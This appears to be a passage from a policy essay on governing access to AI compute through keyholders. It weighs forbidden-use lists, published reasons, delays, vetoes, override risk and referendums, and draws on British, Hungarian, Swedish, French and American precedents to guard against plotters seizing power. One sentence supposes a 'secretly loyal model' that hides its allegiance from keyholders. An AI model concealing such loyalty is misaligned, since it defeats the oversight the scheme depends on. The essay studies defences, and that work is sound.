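A list of forbidden uses is the easiest to defend under Tucker's conditions, because legislators can debate it and courts can check whether keyholders followed it. It might cover models that obey one official's illegal orders, AI control of elections, and changes to the keyholders' own rules. Tucker also notes that a specific goal makes it harder for politicians to change policy by choosing friendly officials. A loyal appointee can easily approve a request under a vague rule, but approving a use that the law explicitly forbids is plainly illegal. A list can't stop a secretly loyal model, because the request would look permitted to the keyholders.

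Voters and legislators could judge keyholders more easily if keyholders published the reasons for their decisions. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, criticizes the government's June action against Anthropic's models for having no clear standard or public explanation. An insulated body that acted this way would be even harder to defend. But a plotter could also use published reasons to rewrite a refused request. For military jobs, keyholders could publish a short statement immediately and the details years later.

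Britain combines delay with a narrow veto. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them alone. But the Lords can block a bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years, so a government can't postpone elections indefinitely without their consent. The Commons might try to abolish this exception first and then postpone the election. Several judges said in a 2005 case that this wouldn't be lawful, but no government has tested it. In a scheme for compute keys, the chips should prevent anyone from similarly removing a veto and then doing what it had blocked.

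The right length of delay depends on the plot. A one-month delay could ruin a coup that relies on surprise, but it would barely hinder a leader who plans to take over the courts and election offices during a four-year term. In that case, the delay would have to last until after the next fair election. Long delays are also risky because the compute needed for a given model keeps falling, so a plotter who waits a year may be able to run the job on a smaller cluster that needs no keys.

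An override is a second way into the cluster, so the scheme is no safer than the easier of the two. If a plotter has a 0.9% chance of capturing enough keyholders and a separate 5% chance of winning an override, the total risk is about 5.9%. Bo's *Supermajority voting rules* shows that a well-chosen supermajority can balance commitment with flexibility to respond to surprises. However, a supermajority of seats may not represent a supermajority of voters. In 2010, Fidesz won 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament with 53% of the vote. Sweden has a better safeguard for changes to its constitution, which need two votes in parliament with an election in between.

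Tucker would also require the law to spell out any override, and would require politicians to tell the legislature and the public when they use it. Even then, a power that politicians mean to hold in reserve can grow. Under a 1934 law, American stock exchanges largely governed themselves while a federal agency kept the power to intervene. In 1975, Congress required the agency's approval for changes to the exchanges' rules. The Cato Institute uses this history to question a 2026 plan in which private experts would test AI models and a federal agency would have final authority.

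Usurpers have used referendums, so even this seemingly most democratic way to override keyholders needs limits. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, France's elected president, seized power in December 1851, arrested opponents and restricted the press. Weeks later, about 92% of voters approved in a referendum. A compute referendum should therefore take place before the job runs and months after anyone proposes the vote. People abroad couldn't vote, so the referendum shouldn't override a foreign keyholder's refusal of a job aimed at them.
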